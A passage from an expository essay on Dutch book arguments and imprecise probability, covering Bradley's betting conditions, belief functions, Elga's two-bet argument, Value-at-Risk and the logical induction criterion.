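In an appendix, Bradley asks what Dominance, Transitivity and Package require on their own. Take two events X and Y that cannot both occur, each with a buying price of 0.3, and compare the two separate tickets with one ticket on "X or Y" at 0.6.

1. The single ticket has the same net result as the two separate tickets in every outcome, so by Dominance, buying it is at least as good as buying them.
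2. Buying each separate ticket at 0.3 is at least as good as selling it, so by Package, buying both is at least as good as selling both.
3. By Dominance again, selling both is at least as good as selling the single ticket at 0.6.

By Transitivity, buying "X or Y" at 0.6 is at least as good as selling it at 0.6, so its buying price is at least 0.6.

No set of bets in this argument loses for certain. The appendix uses a sure loss only to show that a buying price cannot exceed the selling price. Superadditivity, like coherence, therefore rests on the consistency of preferences rather than the threat of a Dutch book.

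Bradley concludes that the three conditions turn buying prices into lower probabilities, with the added assumption that an impossible event has price 0 and a certain one has price 1. Superadditivity is not enough to establish this, since the three pair tickets priced at 0.7 were superadditive and still led to a sure loss. Halpern gives a complete condition, which Anger and Lembcke published in 1985. Suppose a list of events U₁, …, Uₖ covers every outcome in U exactly m + n times and every other outcome exactly m times. Then

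L(U₁) + … + L(Uₖ) ≤ m + nL(U).

Together, the listed tickets pay a guaranteed m plus the return on n tickets on U, so the inequality is coherence applied to tickets. For the earlier pairs priced at 0.6, it gives 1.2 ≤ 1 + L(a), so L(a) must be at least 0.2, the implied price for a.

Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, use an example with four outcomes, a, b, c and d, to show how far simpler rules fall short. The selling price of any pair from a, b and c is 0.5, and they raise the selling price of "a, b or c" slightly above 0.75. The new prices still satisfy subadditivity and several stronger inequalities, but no set of probabilities produces them. Selling a ticket on each of the three pairs brings in 1.5 and requires the reasoner to pay 2 unless d occurs. Selling two tickets on "a, b or c" at 0.75 each has the same result, so the reasoner should be willing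 to sell one at that price.

That last step divides a package of bets in half. Walley's scaling axiom allows this, but Bradley's three conditions only combine bets and never divide them. A reasoner can satisfy all three while agreeing to sell two of these tickets at 0.75 each but refusing to sell just one at that price, much like the earlier reasoner that would stake 1 on tails but not 0.5. Bradley's conclusion therefore also needs a scaling condition. His theorem about exact probabilities does not need one, because a probability requires only additivity, non-negative prices, and a price of 1 for a certain event.

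Bradley also claims that the three conditions make buying prices a belief function, a concept from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. A belief function assigns nonnegative masses that add up to 1 to sets of outcomes, and the belief in an event is the total mass of the sets inside it. In the Ellsberg urn, the masses are 0.3 on red and 0.7 on "blue or yellow". Bradley calculates masses from prices by starting with the smallest events and subtracting from each event's price the masses of the smaller events inside it. But one can do this with any prices, and nothing guarantees that the masses will be nonnegative.

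Corsi and colleagues prove that lower probabilities need not be belief functions once there are three or more outcomes. One case of their example uses three probabilities, each split equally between a different pair of the three outcomes. The lower probability is then 0 for each single outcome and 0.5 for each pair. The pairs therefore receive masses of 0.5 each, so the set of all three outcomes must receive −0.5 to bring the total to 1, and a belief function cannot have negative masses. A reasoner could rank one set of bets at least as high as another exactly when the first set's expectation is at least as high under all three probabilities. This reasoner satisfies Dominance, Transitivity and Package, and its buying prices are these lower probabilities, so Bradley's claim is false.

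Belief functions correspond to a different kind of betting, which Corsi and colleagues credit to Jean-Yves Jaffray. He kept de Finetti's fair prices but let a ticket pay only if the information revealed afterwards guarantees that its event occurred. If the bettors learn only that the marble is not red, the separate tickets on blue and yellow pay nothing, but a ticket on "blue or yellow" pays 1. Its fair price can therefore exceed the sum of the other two prices without creating a Dutch book. Even fair prices have to be additive only if the bettors eventually learn enough to settle every ticket.

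## Missed sure gains

If an incoherent reasoner's prices avoid sure loss, nobody can force it to lose money in every outcome, but it can still end up worse off in every outcome than it needed to be. The reasoner with lower probabilities of 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for "a or b" did so when it refused the joint ticket at 0.50 and bought the separate ones at 0.29 each. The table shows what each choice earns if all three tickets are on sale at once at those prices, leaving out choices that only swap a and b.

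| Tickets bought | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | +0.71 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| a and b | +0.42 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| "a or b" | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| a and "a or b" | +1.21 | +0.21 | −0.79 |
| All three | +0.92 | +0.92 | −1.08 |

At first the reasoner buys the tickets on a and b, which together earn 0.08 less in every outcome than the ticket on "a or b" alone. Once natural extension raises its price for "a or b" to 0.6, it buys all three tickets. This earns 0.92 on a and on b, and no other choice earns that much on both, so none beats it in every outcome. The reasoner now stands to lose 1.08 on c instead of 0.58. But every probability in its credal set gives "a or b" at least 0.6, so its minimum expected gain rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

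Every incoherent reasoner that avoids sure loss can miss a gain in this way, provided it refuses to pay more than its stated prices. For some package and some gamble f₀, the reasoner will buy the package and turn down one or more copies of f₀ offered at slightly above L(f₀), even though buying those copies instead would have left it better off in every outcome. Sometimes the package is empty, and the reasoner just refuses a sure gain.

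Others would find it harder to profit from this than from a sure loss. Whoever sells the tickets on a and b still owes 1 if either occurs. An intermediary could cover that debt by buying the joint ticket from a third party at 0.50, and keep a certain 0.08. But the same trade works against the repaired reasoner, which also pays 0.58 for the two separate tickets, so the profit comes from a price difference in the market and not from incoherence. The practical complaint must be that the reasoner itself forgoes 0.08. This is still what *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) calls "by their fruits" reasoning, which condemns a state of mind because it leads to choices with an undesirable feature.

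### Books of sure gains

Sure gains also pose a problem for the classical Dutch book argument. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that, with fair prices, reversing the bets in any Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. For example, a reasoner with fair prices of 0.6 for both rain and no rain gains 0.2 for certain if someone buys both tickets from it. Bradley reports that Hájek calls a set of bets with a guaranteed gain a "Czech book". If exposure to sure losses is a reason not to violate the axioms of probability, access to sure gains would seem to be a reason to violate them.

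A standard reply is that reasoners who obey the axioms can make sure gains too, once we include bets at better than fair prices. A reasoner whose fair price for each ticket is 0.5 will buy both at 0.4 each and gain 0.2. However, only reasoners who violate the axioms will also accept sure losses.

A reasoner with exact probabilities also never misses a sure gain. It accepts every bet with a positive expectation and refuses every bet with a negative one, which gives it the highest total expectation available. No other choice can do better in every outcome, because that choice would have a higher expectation.

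When a reasoner has separate buying and selling prices, coherence no longer guarantees that it will take a sure gain. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if it rains and another pays 1 if it doesn't, and the reasoner will buy either at 0.4 and sell either at 0.6. These prices are coherent. If both tickets are on sale at 0.45, buying the pair costs 0.90 and returns 1, for a certain gain of 0.10. But 0.45 is above the reasoner's buying price, so it has not committed to buying either ticket and may miss the gain.

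### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses refusals like these to argue for exact probabilities. He considers two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

Someone offers the reasoner Bet A, then offers Bet B as soon as the reasoner has answered. The reasoner knows this in advance, will not change its opinion of H in between, and values money linearly. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational reasoner takes at least one of the bets, because refusing both leaves it 5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true.

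A reasoner with an exact probability for H always takes at least one of the two bets. Bet A has a positive expectation if the probability is below 0.6, and Bet B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Now suppose the reasoner's probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A amounts to buying 25 tickets against H at 0.4 each, and Bet B to buying 25 tickets on H at the same price. The reasoner would buy a ticket against H at up to 0.2 and sell one above 0.9, and it would buy a ticket on H at up to 0.1 and sell one above 0.8. For both tickets, 0.4 lies between the reasoner's buying and selling prices. Although these prices are coherent, the reasoner may refuse A because H could be very likely, and then refuse B because H could be very unlikely.

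Any gap between buying and selling prices is enough for such a pair of bets. If the buying price of a ticket on H is l and its selling price is u, the buying price of a ticket against H is 1 − u. Suppose someone offers each ticket at ε above its buying price. Together they cost 1 − (u − l) + 2ε and return 1, so a reasoner that refuses both misses a certain

(u − l) − 2ε.

The missed gain on each pair of tickets can be arbitrarily close to the width of the gap. Elga's reasoner has a gap of 0.7, so it could miss a gain of almost 17.5 on 25 pairs.

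Elga gives no further argument for his premise. He asks readers to picture someone who refuses both bets and to agree that this person is not perfectly rational. In a footnote, he quotes the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who does not agree. Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would accept neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2, and he answered that "cowards may be rational".

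The missed gain is therefore too broad an argument for coherence. If missing a sure gain is irrational, the reasoner with prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 is at fault, but so is any reasoner that has a gap between its buying and selling prices and refuses offers inside it. If missing a sure gain is not irrational, Elga's reasoner has done nothing wrong, but the missed 0.08 no longer counts against incoherence. The incoherent reasoner bought a poor package while Elga's bought nothing, but this difference doesn't separate the two cases. If Elga's reasoner also accepts some unrelated bet, it too holds a position that is certain to pay 5 less than another it could have held.

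An imprecise reasoner could try to avoid this problem by betting as if H had the middle probability in its range, 0.45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is also too thin to fix an exact price. Worse, bets made by midpoints may not match any exact probability, a problem that the philosopher Sarah Moss found and Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. For example, the earlier credal set has three probabilities, each split equally between a different pair of outcomes, so every outcome has a range from 0 to 0.5 and a midpoint of 0.25. A reasoner who bets by midpoints sells all three tickets for little more than 0.75 and has to pay out 1.

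### Judging packages and plans

The most direct reply is to judge the two bets together. In Bradley's version of Ellsberg's urn, tickets on blue and yellow at 0.1 each and on red at 0.3 cost 0.5 in total and return 1 whichever marble is drawn. His very cautious reasoner would refuse the blue and yellow tickets separately, but it accepts the whole set under his Dominance condition because the set guarantees a gain of 0.5. Coherence likewise requires Elga's reasoner to accept A and B as a single contract, since together they guarantee a gain of 5.

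This deals with bets that are offered together, and Bradley limits his paper to those. Elga's are offered one after the other. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the reasoner then never faces a choice between both bets and neither. It decides on A first, and by the time it decides on B, it either already holds A or can no longer take it. The usual dominance principle forbids choosing an option when another option in the same choice is better in every outcome, so neither refusal violates it.

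The reasoner could link the two choices by planning to accept B if it refuses A. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, her choice about B has the same results as if nobody had offered A. Elga concludes that refusing B cannot be irrational in one situation and rational in the other. He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but the sequence is not. He also rejects the idea that refusing A should narrow her range for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make B attractive. On that view, someone who chose a suede jacket over a rain poncho would have to become confident of dry weather without any new evidence about the weather.

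Elga's premise is that refusing both bets is irrational, yet he judges each of Sally's choices only by the options she still has. These views are consistent because he blames the imprecise opinion rather than either refusal. But someone who agrees with him about Sally could equally well reject the premise, since the certain 5 is no longer available by the time she refuses B.

Anyone who excuses Elga's reasoner because it can compare plans must also excuse an incoherent reasoner that can do the same. If the incoherent reasoner compared whole rows of the ticket table before buying, it would see that the joint ticket is better than the two separate ones, and it would avoid that mistake without first raising its price for "a or b".

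### Looking ahead

Several philosophers answered Elga with the maximin rule, which picks the option whose lowest expectation over the credal set is highest. Maximin rejects each bet on its own because the bet's lowest expectation is negative. But a reasoner that foresees both offers also considers whether it will already hold the first bet when the second is offered. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, calculates the lowest expectations for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.8.

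| | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

If the reasoner accepts A, it will then accept B, and if it refuses A, it will refuse B. It is in effect choosing between a sure gain of 5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich published this answer, and Seidenfeld had already raised closely related points in correspondence. Elga concedes in his errata that maximin escapes his argument. Chandler proves a general version for all ranges of probability, assuming the reasoner is certain it will choose rationally later, remember its first choice and keep the same opinion of H.

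Under those assumptions, a maximin reasoner that foresees every offer never misses a sure gain. At each step it aims for the reachable total result with the highest minimum expectation, so it ends with a total whose minimum expectation was the highest available at the start. A total that paid more in every outcome would have had a higher minimum expectation. Missed sure gains therefore give a reasoner a reason to move towards exact probabilities only if it judges each offer by itself.

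The argument for coherence still fails if the reasoner looks ahead, because the same proof works for any fixed ranking of totals that puts one above another whenever it pays more in every outcome. Such a ranking is compatible with the incoherent prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For instance, the reasoner could buy the ticket on a at 0.29 and then decline the other two because it already holds that ticket, even though it would buy any one of the three alone at any price below the stated one. No row of the ticket table does better than the ticket on a in every outcome, so this reasoner has missed no sure gain. It has given up the package principle, and Walley's theory does not describe it, but a critic cannot point to any practical disadvantage.

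Maximin also departs from Walley's theory. Under Walley's rule for preferences, only the difference between two positions matters, so the reasoner's attitude to B should be the same whether or not it holds A. Under maximin, B is worth taking after A but not alone. Elga mentions another drawback of maximin, which is that it sometimes requires a reasoner to pay to avoid relevant information.

Rules that leave more choices open give a different result. E-admissibility, for example, permits any option that has the highest expectation under at least one probability in the credal set. Chandler considers a set with only two probabilities, one certain that H is true and the other certain that it is false. Suppose the reasoner thinks it has an even chance of taking B later, whatever it does about A. Under the first probability, accepting A has an expectation of −2.5 and refusing it 7.5, so the reasoner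 may refuse A. Under the second, B has an expectation of −10, so the reasoner may later refuse B as well, even though no single probability in the set justifies both refusals. (Chandler's printed calculation attributes the first refusal to the wrong probability, but his conclusion holds.)

Mahtani accepts that refusing both bets is irrational and tries to restore Elga's argument. She argues that someone with imprecise probabilities will bet unstably and so cannot predict their own choice about B, which the maximin calculation depends on. She allows that this stronger version may also have an answer, though not an easy one. Her objection seems less troubling for a reasoner that computes every choice from a fixed credal set by a fixed rule.

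### Rejecting the premise

One can also deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend decision rules that permit, but do not require, a reasoner to refuse both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted this consequence of his own theory in the 1980s. He saw no obligation to choose by the same probability on both occasions.

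The Encyclopedia adds that if Elga's argument worked, a parallel one would show that people can rank any two goods. Suppose someone cannot rank two jobs, even when one comes with a small bonus. They might give up the job with the bonus for the other one, then return to the first job without the bonus. They have lost the bonus through two permissible choices, but it would be strange to infer that the jobs must have an exact order of merit.

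This comparison makes it easier to believe that imprecise opinions are rational, and I don't think Elga's appeal to intuition is a decisive argument against it.

 But it also removes the practical case for coherence: if a reasoner may let a certain 5 go, it may also let 0.08 go.

### Commitments instead of losses

The incoherent reasoner prices a package below the sum of its parts, at 0.4 instead of 0.6, whereas Elga's reasoner prices it above the sum, since the lowest expectation is −5 for bet A and −7.5 for bet B, but +5 for the two together.

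Under the package principle, a reasoner who accepts each bet separately is committed to accepting both together, but it can accept both together without being committed to either alone, because each may be attractive only as a hedge for the other. Bet A does badly if H is likely and Bet B does badly if H is unlikely, but no probability of H makes both do badly. Elga's reasoner has therefore overlooked nothing that follows from its own prices. The incoherent reasoner has overlooked that its prices already commit it to paying up to 0.6 for "a or b". On this defence of coherence, the reasoner's fault is that oversight, and the missed gain of 0.08 is only a result of it.

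Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, defends the classical argument in a similar way. He does not think the threat of losing money can be the point, because no clever bookmaker knows people's degrees of belief and can compel them to bet. Instead, he argues that a degree of belief of 2/3 justifies regarding a bet at odds of 2 to 1 as fair, other things being equal. If one set of beliefs justifies bets that together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs. This would be true even of a being that had beliefs but no preferences, and so never wanted to bet. Christensen admits that his argument is not conclusive, because it relies on an intuitive link between beliefs and fair bets.

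His argument doesn't establish coherence as it stands, because it still uses a guaranteed loss to identify the faulty beliefs. To extend it, we need the principle that anyone who has reason to accept a package also has reason to accept anything that pays more.

Brian Skyrms, following Ramsey, offers another version, in which the laws of probability are conditions for valuing the same bets consistently however they are described. The incoherent reasoner violates this standard by valuing the same payoff less as one ticket than as two. But Elga's reasoner may violate it too, because it accepts A and B as one contract and may refuse them as two separate offers. If the value of a package must always equal the sum of the values of its parts, prices must be exact. A defence of coherence without precision therefore has to require only that a reasoner who accepts the parts also accepts the package,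 and not the reverse.

The defence from commitments separates coherence from precision, which counting missed gains could not do, but it no longer relies on exploitation. The reasoner that buys a ticket on *a* and then declines the others suffers no sure loss and misses no sure gain. To call it irrational, one must already assume that accepting each of two bets commits the reasoner to accepting both, and a reasoner that rejects the package principle denies this.

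## Restricted sets of bets

Someone who accepts the package principle still has to decide which bets may go into the package. Avoiding sure loss, coherence and precision all require that no permitted combination of bets loses in every outcome, and they differ only in which combinations they permit.

Suppose a reasoner states one price L(f) for each gamble f. A bet on f at that price pays f − L(f), and a bet against f pays L(f) − f. The table lists the betting schemes that Pelessoni and Vicig compare, allowing stakes of any size, and adds what each scheme requires in terms of probabilities.

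| Bets an opponent may combine | Condition for no certain loss | Probabilities that must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of bets on gambles | Avoiding sure loss | One that makes every bet on a gamble fair or better |
| The same, plus a bet against one gamble | Coherence | For each gamble, one that does this and makes the bet on that gamble exactly fair |
| Any number of bets on and against gambles | Linear prevision | One that makes every bet exactly fair |

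Avoiding sure loss is enough to protect the reasoner from an opponent who can use only trades the reasoner accepts. Such an opponent must pay at least the selling price U(f) for f, and this sale is equivalent to the reasoner buying −f. The extra bet used for coherence is a sale at the reasoner's buying price, which the reasoner never agreed to. The table therefore does not show that coherence protects against a more resourceful opponent.

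The definition of coherence allows a bet against only one of the prices because it tests them one at a time. If it allowed bets against any number of them, it would test whether all the prices could be exactly right together, and only a reasoner with fair prices claims this.

### Four gambles priced at zero

An example from Miranda separates these tests. There are five outcomes and four gambles, and every gamble has a price of 0.

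| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| g₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| g₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| g₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − g₄ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last row shows a certain loss of 1 from bets on g₁ and g₂ and against g₃ and g₄. No smaller set of these gambles produces a certain loss. Only g₃ pays anything on x₁, so a loss there requires a bet against g₃. Likewise, a loss on x₂ requires a bet against g₄. Once the bets against g₃ and g₄ are fixed, the total payoffs on x₄ and x₅ depend only on the bets involving g₁ and g₂, and a loss on both outcomes requires a bet on each of these gambles.

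The zeros are therefore coherent as buying prices, because a scheme with one bet against cannot include both g₃ and g₄. They are also coherent as selling prices, because a scheme with any number of sales and one purchase cannot include purchases of both g₁ and g₂. But they are not coherent as fair prices, because no single probability makes all four bets fair at 0. The bets g₁, g₂ and g₃ are fair at that price if x₂ is certain, and g₄ is fair if x₁ is certain.

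Suppose the reasoner has stated only the buying prices. The natural extension of these prices gives g₃ a selling price of 2 and g₄ a selling price of 1, because the stated prices don't rule out x₃ or x₂ being certain. An opponent who attempts the trades in the last row then has to pay 3 for g₃ and g₄, so the reasoner gains 2 in every outcome. It would lose 1 only if it had already agreed to sell them at 0.

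### Two bets at a time

Another way to restrict the opponent is to limit how many bets it may combine. Walley considered such limits in an appendix to his 1991 book, and Pelessoni and Vicig (2016), in *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions*, extended them to conditional bets. If the opponent may make only one bet, on or against a gamble, each price just has to lie between the gamble's lowest and highest rewards. With two bets, the condition is 2-coherence:

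sup { s₁[f₁ − L(f₁)] − s₀[f₀ − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0 for every s₁ ≥ 0 and every s₀.

A positive s₀ is a bet against f₀, and a negative s₀ is a bet on f₀, so the opponent then has two bets on gambles. If both stakes must equal 1, the opponent can only exchange one gamble for another, and the condition is called 2-convexity.

When the reasoner has priced a linear space of gambles, 2-convexity amounts to the rule that

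L(f) − L(g) ≤ sup (f − g).

The prices of two gambles may differ by no more than their payoffs can. So a gamble that always pays at least as much as another never has a lower price, and adding a fixed amount to a gamble's payoff adds the same amount to its price. 2-coherence also requires that prices scale with the stakes and that no buying price exceed the corresponding selling price. The only usual requirement for coherence that it omits is superlinearity, the rule that the buying price of a package of gambles is at least the sum of their individual buying prices.

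Without that rule, a 2-coherent reasoner can face a sure loss. The earlier prices, 0.7 for each ticket on a pair of outcomes and 0 for each single ticket, are 2-coherent because any two bets on or against these tickets leave some outcome in which the opponent does not win. Yet buying all three pair tickets loses 0.1 for certain. Conversely, the reasoner that prices every gamble at its lowest reward less 1 avoids sure loss but fails even the test with a single bet, so neither condition implies the other.

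2-convexity is weaker still. Suppose a reasoner prices every gamble at its lowest reward plus 1. The overpricing cancels when the reasoner exchanges one gamble for another, so the prices are 2-convex. But the reasoner would pay almost 1 for a gamble that always pays 0. Pelessoni and Vicig recommend also requiring the zero gamble to have a price of 0, a condition they call centring. Centring then keeps every price between the gamble's lowest and highest rewards.

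The same problem affects the convex previsions in Pelessoni and Vicig's earlier paper, where the opponent may bet on any number of gambles and against one, provided the total stakes on each side are equal. Centring has a stronger effect there, because centred convex prices always avoid sure loss. These prices still need not scale with the stakes, which suits a trader who would pay less than twice as much for twice the quantity because a large holding is hard to sell.

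Raising the limit on combined bets from three to four or five gives successively stronger conditions if the reasoner prices only a few gambles. Walley's example has four outcomes, a, b, c and d. Every ticket on two or three outcomes that include a costs 0.5, the ticket that always pays costs 1, and all other tickets cost 0. No combination of three bets loses for certain. But an opponent can make the reasoner lose 0.5 in every outcome by combining four bets: one unit each on "a or b", "a or c" and "a or d", and two units against a.

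A limit on the number of bets weakens the conclusion only if it is below three or if the reasoner does not price packages of gambles. With three bets, an opponent can bet on two gambles and against their sum, so the price of the sum must be at least the two prices added together. The package of "a or b" and "a or c" must then cost at least 1, and adding "a or d" raises the minimum to 1.5. That larger package pays the same as a guaranteed 1 plus two tickets on a, so a ticket on a must cost at least 0.25, which rules out a price of 0. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that, on a linear space, coherence under any limit of three or more bets is equivalent to full coherence.

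### Value-at-Risk

Banks and insurers use a measure that satisfies the two-bet conditions at ordinary settings and can still fail to avoid sure loss. Value-at-Risk, which Pelessoni and Vicig call probably the most widespread risk measure, gives the reserve that a firm should hold against a position of uncertain future value X. For a chosen level α, often 1 or 5 per cent,

VaR(X) = −inf { x : P(X ≤ x) > α }.

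With this reserve added, the chance of ending below zero is at most α. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, interpret a risk measure as the smallest payment someone would accept to take on the position. If we ignore interest, the negative of the reserve is then a buying price for X.

Their counterexample uses positions that each lose 1 in a different scenario. Suppose there are twenty equally likely scenarios and twenty positions, and α is 5 per cent. Each position has a 5 per cent chance of a loss, which does not exceed α, so its Value-at-Risk is 0. Someone who relies on the measure will take on each position for an arbitrarily small fee. But one of the scenarios must occur, so anyone who holds all the positions is certain to lose 1, less the fees. In general, positions of this kind lead to a sure loss exactly when α is at least the probability of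 the most likely scenario.

A smaller α makes the measure more prudent and a sure loss less likely. With m possible scenarios, any α below 1/m avoids sure loss, but at 1 per cent this guarantee covers fewer than a hundred scenarios, too few to be of much use for a real portfolio. A broader condition requires only one scenario in which every position does well enough that its chance of doing the same or worse exceeds α. For a finite portfolio, this means one scenario in which no position does exceptionally badly. This condition makes plausible Pelessoni and Vicig's view that Value-at-Risk avoids sure loss in many practical cases.

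The measure is always centred 2-convex, but it can fail 2-coherence. For example, if a position is equally likely to lose 1 or gain 2 and α is 60 per cent, the buying price is 2 for the position and 1 for its negative, so a buyer would pay 3 in total for two gambles that cancel. But no one uses such a level. If α is below 50 per cent, the median lies between the buying and selling prices of every position, and the measure is 2-coherent on a linear space. An opponent limited to two bets could not exploit a firm using the 5 per cent level, but one who could offer it twenty positions might.

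Sure losses can matter even when no bookmaker is trying to exploit them. Pelessoni and Vicig point out that a regulator who is liable for a company's debts may bear the sure loss, even though both the regulator and the company are trying to prevent it.

Incoherence without a sure loss also matters to a regulator, but natural extension may correct it by lowering a reserve when the regulator needs reserves raised. Suppose one position loses 2 with probability 0.02 and another loses 1 with probability 0.04, and the two losses never occur together. Value-at-Risk at the 5 per cent level requires no reserve for either position alone, but a reserve of 1 for the two together. If the two zero reserves are treated as commitments, natural extension lowers the joint reserve to 0. A regulator that forbids any reserve below Value-at-Risk must instead raise the separate reserves until they total at least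 1. Coherence doesn't determine how to divide that total between the two positions.

### When a ticket pays

In the bets described so far, every bettor eventually learns which outcome occurred. Under Jaffray's rule, which Corsi and colleagues consider alongside the usual one, bettors may learn less than that, and a ticket pays only if what they learn guarantees that its event occurred. Prices are still fair, in the sense that a bettor can either buy or sell a ticket at the same price.

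A sure loss is now a combination of bets that loses whatever the bettors learn, including when they learn nothing. By Jaffray's theorem, a set of fair prices avoids such a loss if and only if it extends to a belief function. An additive probability is a belief function with masses only on single outcomes.

The same prices can therefore pass under one betting scheme but fail under another. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the prices are 0 for each single ticket, 0.5 for each pair and 1 for the ticket that always pays under the ordinary rule. These are coherent as buying prices in Walley's scheme, and they appeared earlier as lower probabilities that are not a belief function. Now suppose a reasoner treats them as fair prices under Jaffray's rule. An opponent sells the reasoner the three pair tickets for 1.5, then buys the three single tickets from the reasoner for 0 and the ticket that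 always pays for 1.

| What the bettors learn | Pair tickets pay the reasoner | Reasoner pays on single tickets | Reasoner pays on the ticket for all outcomes | Net result after prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact outcome | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Only that it is in a certain pair | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

The reasoner loses at least 0.5 in every case. The argument therefore still has force under Jaffray's rule, but it no longer establishes additivity, as the earlier tickets on blue and yellow showed.

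### Which propositions are on offer

An opponent also needs tickets to trade. In the last example, suppose nobody sells tickets on single outcomes, and the reasoner prices only the three pairs, at 0.5 each. A belief function with a mass of 0.25 on each outcome and 0.25 on all three together now fits these prices, because each pair contains two outcomes with a total mass of 0.5. The sure loss depended on the single tickets, so an opponent cannot force it with bets on pairs alone.

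Corsi and colleagues prove that in every setting with at least three outcomes, one can choose some events for which a set of prices extends to a coherent lower probability exactly when it extends to a belief function, even though the two kinds of measure differ on the full set of events. On the events they choose, some prices extend to both kinds of measure but not to an exact probability. With tickets on only one proposition, any price from 0 to 1 extends to all three, so the distinction disappears.

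This limits what we can infer from a reasoner's record of avoiding losses. A reasoner may have consistent prices for the questions people ask it, while its opinions on other questions would combine with those prices into a sure loss. It may also have no opinions beyond the prices of the three pairs, in which case further tickets would reveal no mistake.

Even a market in every proposition tests only prices. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, imagine someone whose degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation do not add up to 1. If b(A) is the degree of belief in A, the bet that this person regards as fair has a price of

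b(A) / [b(A) + b(not A)].

Someone whose degrees of belief are all twice the probabilities will therefore bet at the ordinary probabilities, and no Dutch book exists against them. A conclusion about belief requires an additional premise that links belief to price.

### Traders with limited computing power

All these schemes assume the opponent can find any losing combination, however hard the search. They also treat logical impossibilities as outcomes that cannot occur, a standard that is hard to meet when the bets concern mathematics. If a reasoner's fair price for "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" is 0.1, anyone who has computed the digit can make a certain profit. To be safe, the reasoner would have to know every such digit. Even checking whether prices for ordinary logical formulas match some probability distribution is NP-complete.

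*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) weakens the demand by restricting the opponent to betting strategies that can be computed efficiently.

- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ …, such as the theorems that a program has proved by each day.
- A market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day n. The reasoner is the market, and it buys and sells any amount at that price. A ticket on a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true.
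- A world is plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects the rules of propositional logic and makes everything in Dₙ true.
- A trader has a strategy for each day, which specifies how much of each sentence to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that is polynomial in n.

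Let V(n, W) be the trader's total net result from its trades up to day n if W is the true world. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ V(n, W) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to the deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

In one way this criterion is much weaker than avoiding sure loss, because it allows any finite loss. Suppose the market prices a sentence and its negation at 0.6 each. A trader who sells one ticket on each gains 0.2 in every plausible world. If the market kept these prices forever, the trader could repeat the sale every day and profit without limit, so the market would fail the criterion. But the market can still satisfy the criterion if it keeps these prices for a million days and then corrects them. Changing the prices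 on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market satisfies the criterion, since a finite number of trades can add only a finite amount to a trader's profits.

In another way the criterion is stronger, because the trader's profit need not be certain. Suppose the price of a sentence that the deductive process will never prove or refute falls towards 0. A trader can buy one ticket when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, and so on. (A strategy has to be continuous, so the real version buys gradually around each threshold.) The trader spends less than 1 in total, but the number of its tickets grows without limit and a world in which they all pay always remains plausible, so it exploits the market without any guaranteed gain. The price of the sentence must therefore stay bounded away from 0, although an ordinary probability could assign it 0 without leading to a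 sure loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices in such a market converge, and that the limits form a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. They also show that if a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, the market's price for the theorem listed on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find. These results don't constrain the prices on any given day, and they set no general limit on how long an error can last. They also don't support exact probabilities over imprecise ones, because the setup already requires the market to buy and sell at one price.

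The paper includes an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. On each day it simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets and looks for prices at which their combined trades cannot make more than a negligible profit. Such prices exist because the trading strategies are continuous. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and it does much more computation than any of the traders it guards against. A trader with more computing time might still take money from it forever. For example, if efficient traders can only guess at certain remote digits of pi, the price of each possible digit will settle at about 0.1, and someone with enough time to compute the digits can profit from every one.

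### Promises and repeated decisions

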